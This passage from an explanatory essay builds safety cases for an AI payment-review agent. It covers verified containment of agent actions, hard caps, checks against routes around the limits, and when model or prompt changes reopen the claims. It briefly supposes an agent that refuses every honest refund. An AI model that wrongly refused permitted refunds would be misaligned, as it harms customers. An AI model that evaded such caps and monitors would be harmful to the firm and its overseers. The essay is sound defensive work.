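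The idea is older than language models. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a *reference monitor* as a mechanism that enforces a security policy by checking every relevant access. It has to resist tampering and be small enough to analyse. In *Simplex* designs for physical systems, an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or switch to a verified fallback, as *ADMITBench* (2026) explains. Foster recommends the same division for agents, because proving properties of every plan an agent might generate may be intractable.

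*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a small agent framework called PocketFlow lets through only permitted effects, whatever sequence of actions the AI returns. The proof treats the AI as a function that may return any action from a fixed set of types. The agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the proof-checking language Dafny verified each path in under three seconds.

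The guarantee doesn't depend on how capable or honest the model is, so a new model doesn't invalidate it. But it requires every outside effect to pass through the verified software, and a general-purpose shell would make the guarantee almost worthless. Moon and Varshney also exclude anything that depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as whether it is telling the truth.

A less obvious danger is that a proof can pass every quality check even though its safety property applies to nothing. This happened in their experiments with one agent, whose most important effects had no field in the standard template. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty, so the property was true only because there was nothing for it to cover. The payment firm would make the same mistake if it proved that recorded refunds never exceed $1,000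 a day but did not record any refunds.

The proof also does not cover operations that happen at the same time (concurrency), so a firm with a machine-checked proof would still need to test its refund cap with fifty simultaneous requests.

Payments also lack the safe fallback that makes Simplex attractive. A backup controller can keep a plane flying, but holding a payment protects the firm and harms the customer. The safety case can therefore rely mostly on an outside limit for its argument about the firm's losses, but not for its argument that customers get the right decision.

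### The payment check's safety case, twice

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about robots, recommends that a safety case's top claim specify the versions, tools, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. For the rule engine, the top claim could be "Version 1 of the decision table is acceptably safe for approving, holding or declining card payments of up to $10,000." The results in both versions of the case are invented.

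| Claim for the rule engine | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every outcome follows from the written rules | Eight rows that staff have read and approved, and a match between the stored and running tables |
| The check never approves a payment of $500 or more from a higher-risk country on a new device | Printout of all 72 cases, and tests of the amount bands and lookups |
| The check always approves a payment under $2,000 on a known device | The same printout |
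| The firm can reproduce any past decision | Monthly re-runs of stored payments, with no mismatches |
| Fewer than about one approval in 1,000 is fraudulent, with 95% confidence | 3,000 random approvals with no fraud |
| One wrong approval can cost at most $10,000 | Test of the payment ceiling |
| Staff catch at least 63% of the frauds planted in the queue | 45 of 60 caught |

The later system needs a longer top claim: "Table version 8 and the review agent, with its named model, prompt 31 and tool code 12, are acceptably safe for deciding card payments of up to $10,000 and refunds of up to $200, within the daily limits."

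| Claim for the agent with capped actions | Evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy permits every release and refund the agent makes | Log of the limit-checking software | Narrowed: the policy no longer determines the outcome |
| The system never approves a payment of $500 or more from a higher-risk country on a new device | Printout of all 576 cases, and scripted attempts to release declined payments or edit the device field | Kept, with the condition that the agent can't change recorded facts |
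| No claim that the system always approves any kind of payment | None | Dropped: a score, count or flagged message can put any payment on hold |
| Staff receive every payment still on hold after four hours | Daily count of overdue payments | Added |
| The firm can re-run the table and the limits, and play back the agent's steps | Re-runs on stored values, and a comparison of the agent's log with the tools' log | Narrowed |
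| Fewer than five in 1,000 of the agent's releases are fraudulent, with 95% confidence | One fraud in 1,000 random releases by this model and prompt | Narrowed: a separate, looser bound that expires with the version |
| One wrong approval can cost at most $10,000, and the agent's releases and refunds at most $6,000 a day | Tests of every cap, including simultaneous requests | Kept, with a daily limit added |
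| No payment of $500 or more leaves the queue without staff approval | Scripted release requests | Added |
| The agent can act only through the limit-checking software | Search for keys, and attempts to reach other systems | Added |
| Staff catch an agreed share of planted errors in the payments the agent leaves to them | A new test with the agent's notes on screen | Narrowed: the old catch rate no longer applies |

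The second safety case is longer than the first but gives customers less assurance. Most of the new claims protect the firm's money. An agent that refused every honest refund request would satisfy all the new claims, so the firm should also check a random sample of refused requests. Until it does, the safety case should list wrongful refusals as an unmeasured risk.

Moon and Varshney's method could support several of these claims, including the daily limit and the staff approval rule, but not the fraud rate or the catch rate, which the firm still has to measure on the people and payments involved.

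### Changes that should reopen the case

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends checking an agent on a schedule and after changes to its model, data sources, permissions or tool interfaces. The payment firm should also check the agent after changes to prompts or volume.

| Change | Example | Claims to reopen | Evidence that still stands |
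|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the agent's model | Fraud among releases, staff catch rate | Printout of the table, tests of the caps |
| Prompt | The firm tells the agent to trust regular customers more | Fraud among releases, staff catch rate | Printout of the table, tests of the caps |
| Tool | The agent gains a tool that changes phone numbers | List of possible effects, routes around the limits, fraud among releases | Printout of the table |
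| Data source | A new supplier provides the device log | The "never approves" claim, fraud rates | Tests of the caps |
| Permission | The release limit rises from $500 to $1,000 | Staff approval, fraud among releases | The $6,000 daily bound, if the daily caps stay the same |
| Volume | Payments double | The four-hour deadline, staff catch rate, simultaneous requests | Printout of the table |

A change in payment volume is easy to overlook because nobody edits the system. If payments double and the error rate stays the same, the number of wrong decisions doubles. The agent may use up its daily release limit by noon, leaving staff with a longer queue and less time for each case.

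The firm doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. If a new prompt can't affect the code that enforces the caps, the firm can keep its test results for that code and spend the time checking a new sample of releases. It should repeat more tests when it can't tell what a change affects, as with a new model.

Unannounced changes are harder to handle, such as when a provider replaces a model but keeps its name. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes a measure called *invalidation latency*. The payment firm could define it as the time between an assumption becoming false and the firm withdrawing the claims that depend on it. To measure it, an engineer could secretly switch the model in a test copy of the system and time how long the monitors take to react.

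Under the daily caps, the maximum loss grows with that delay. The agent can lose at most $6,000 if test messages reveal a changed model within a day, and at most $360,000 if the firm finds out only when fraud reports arrive 60 days later.
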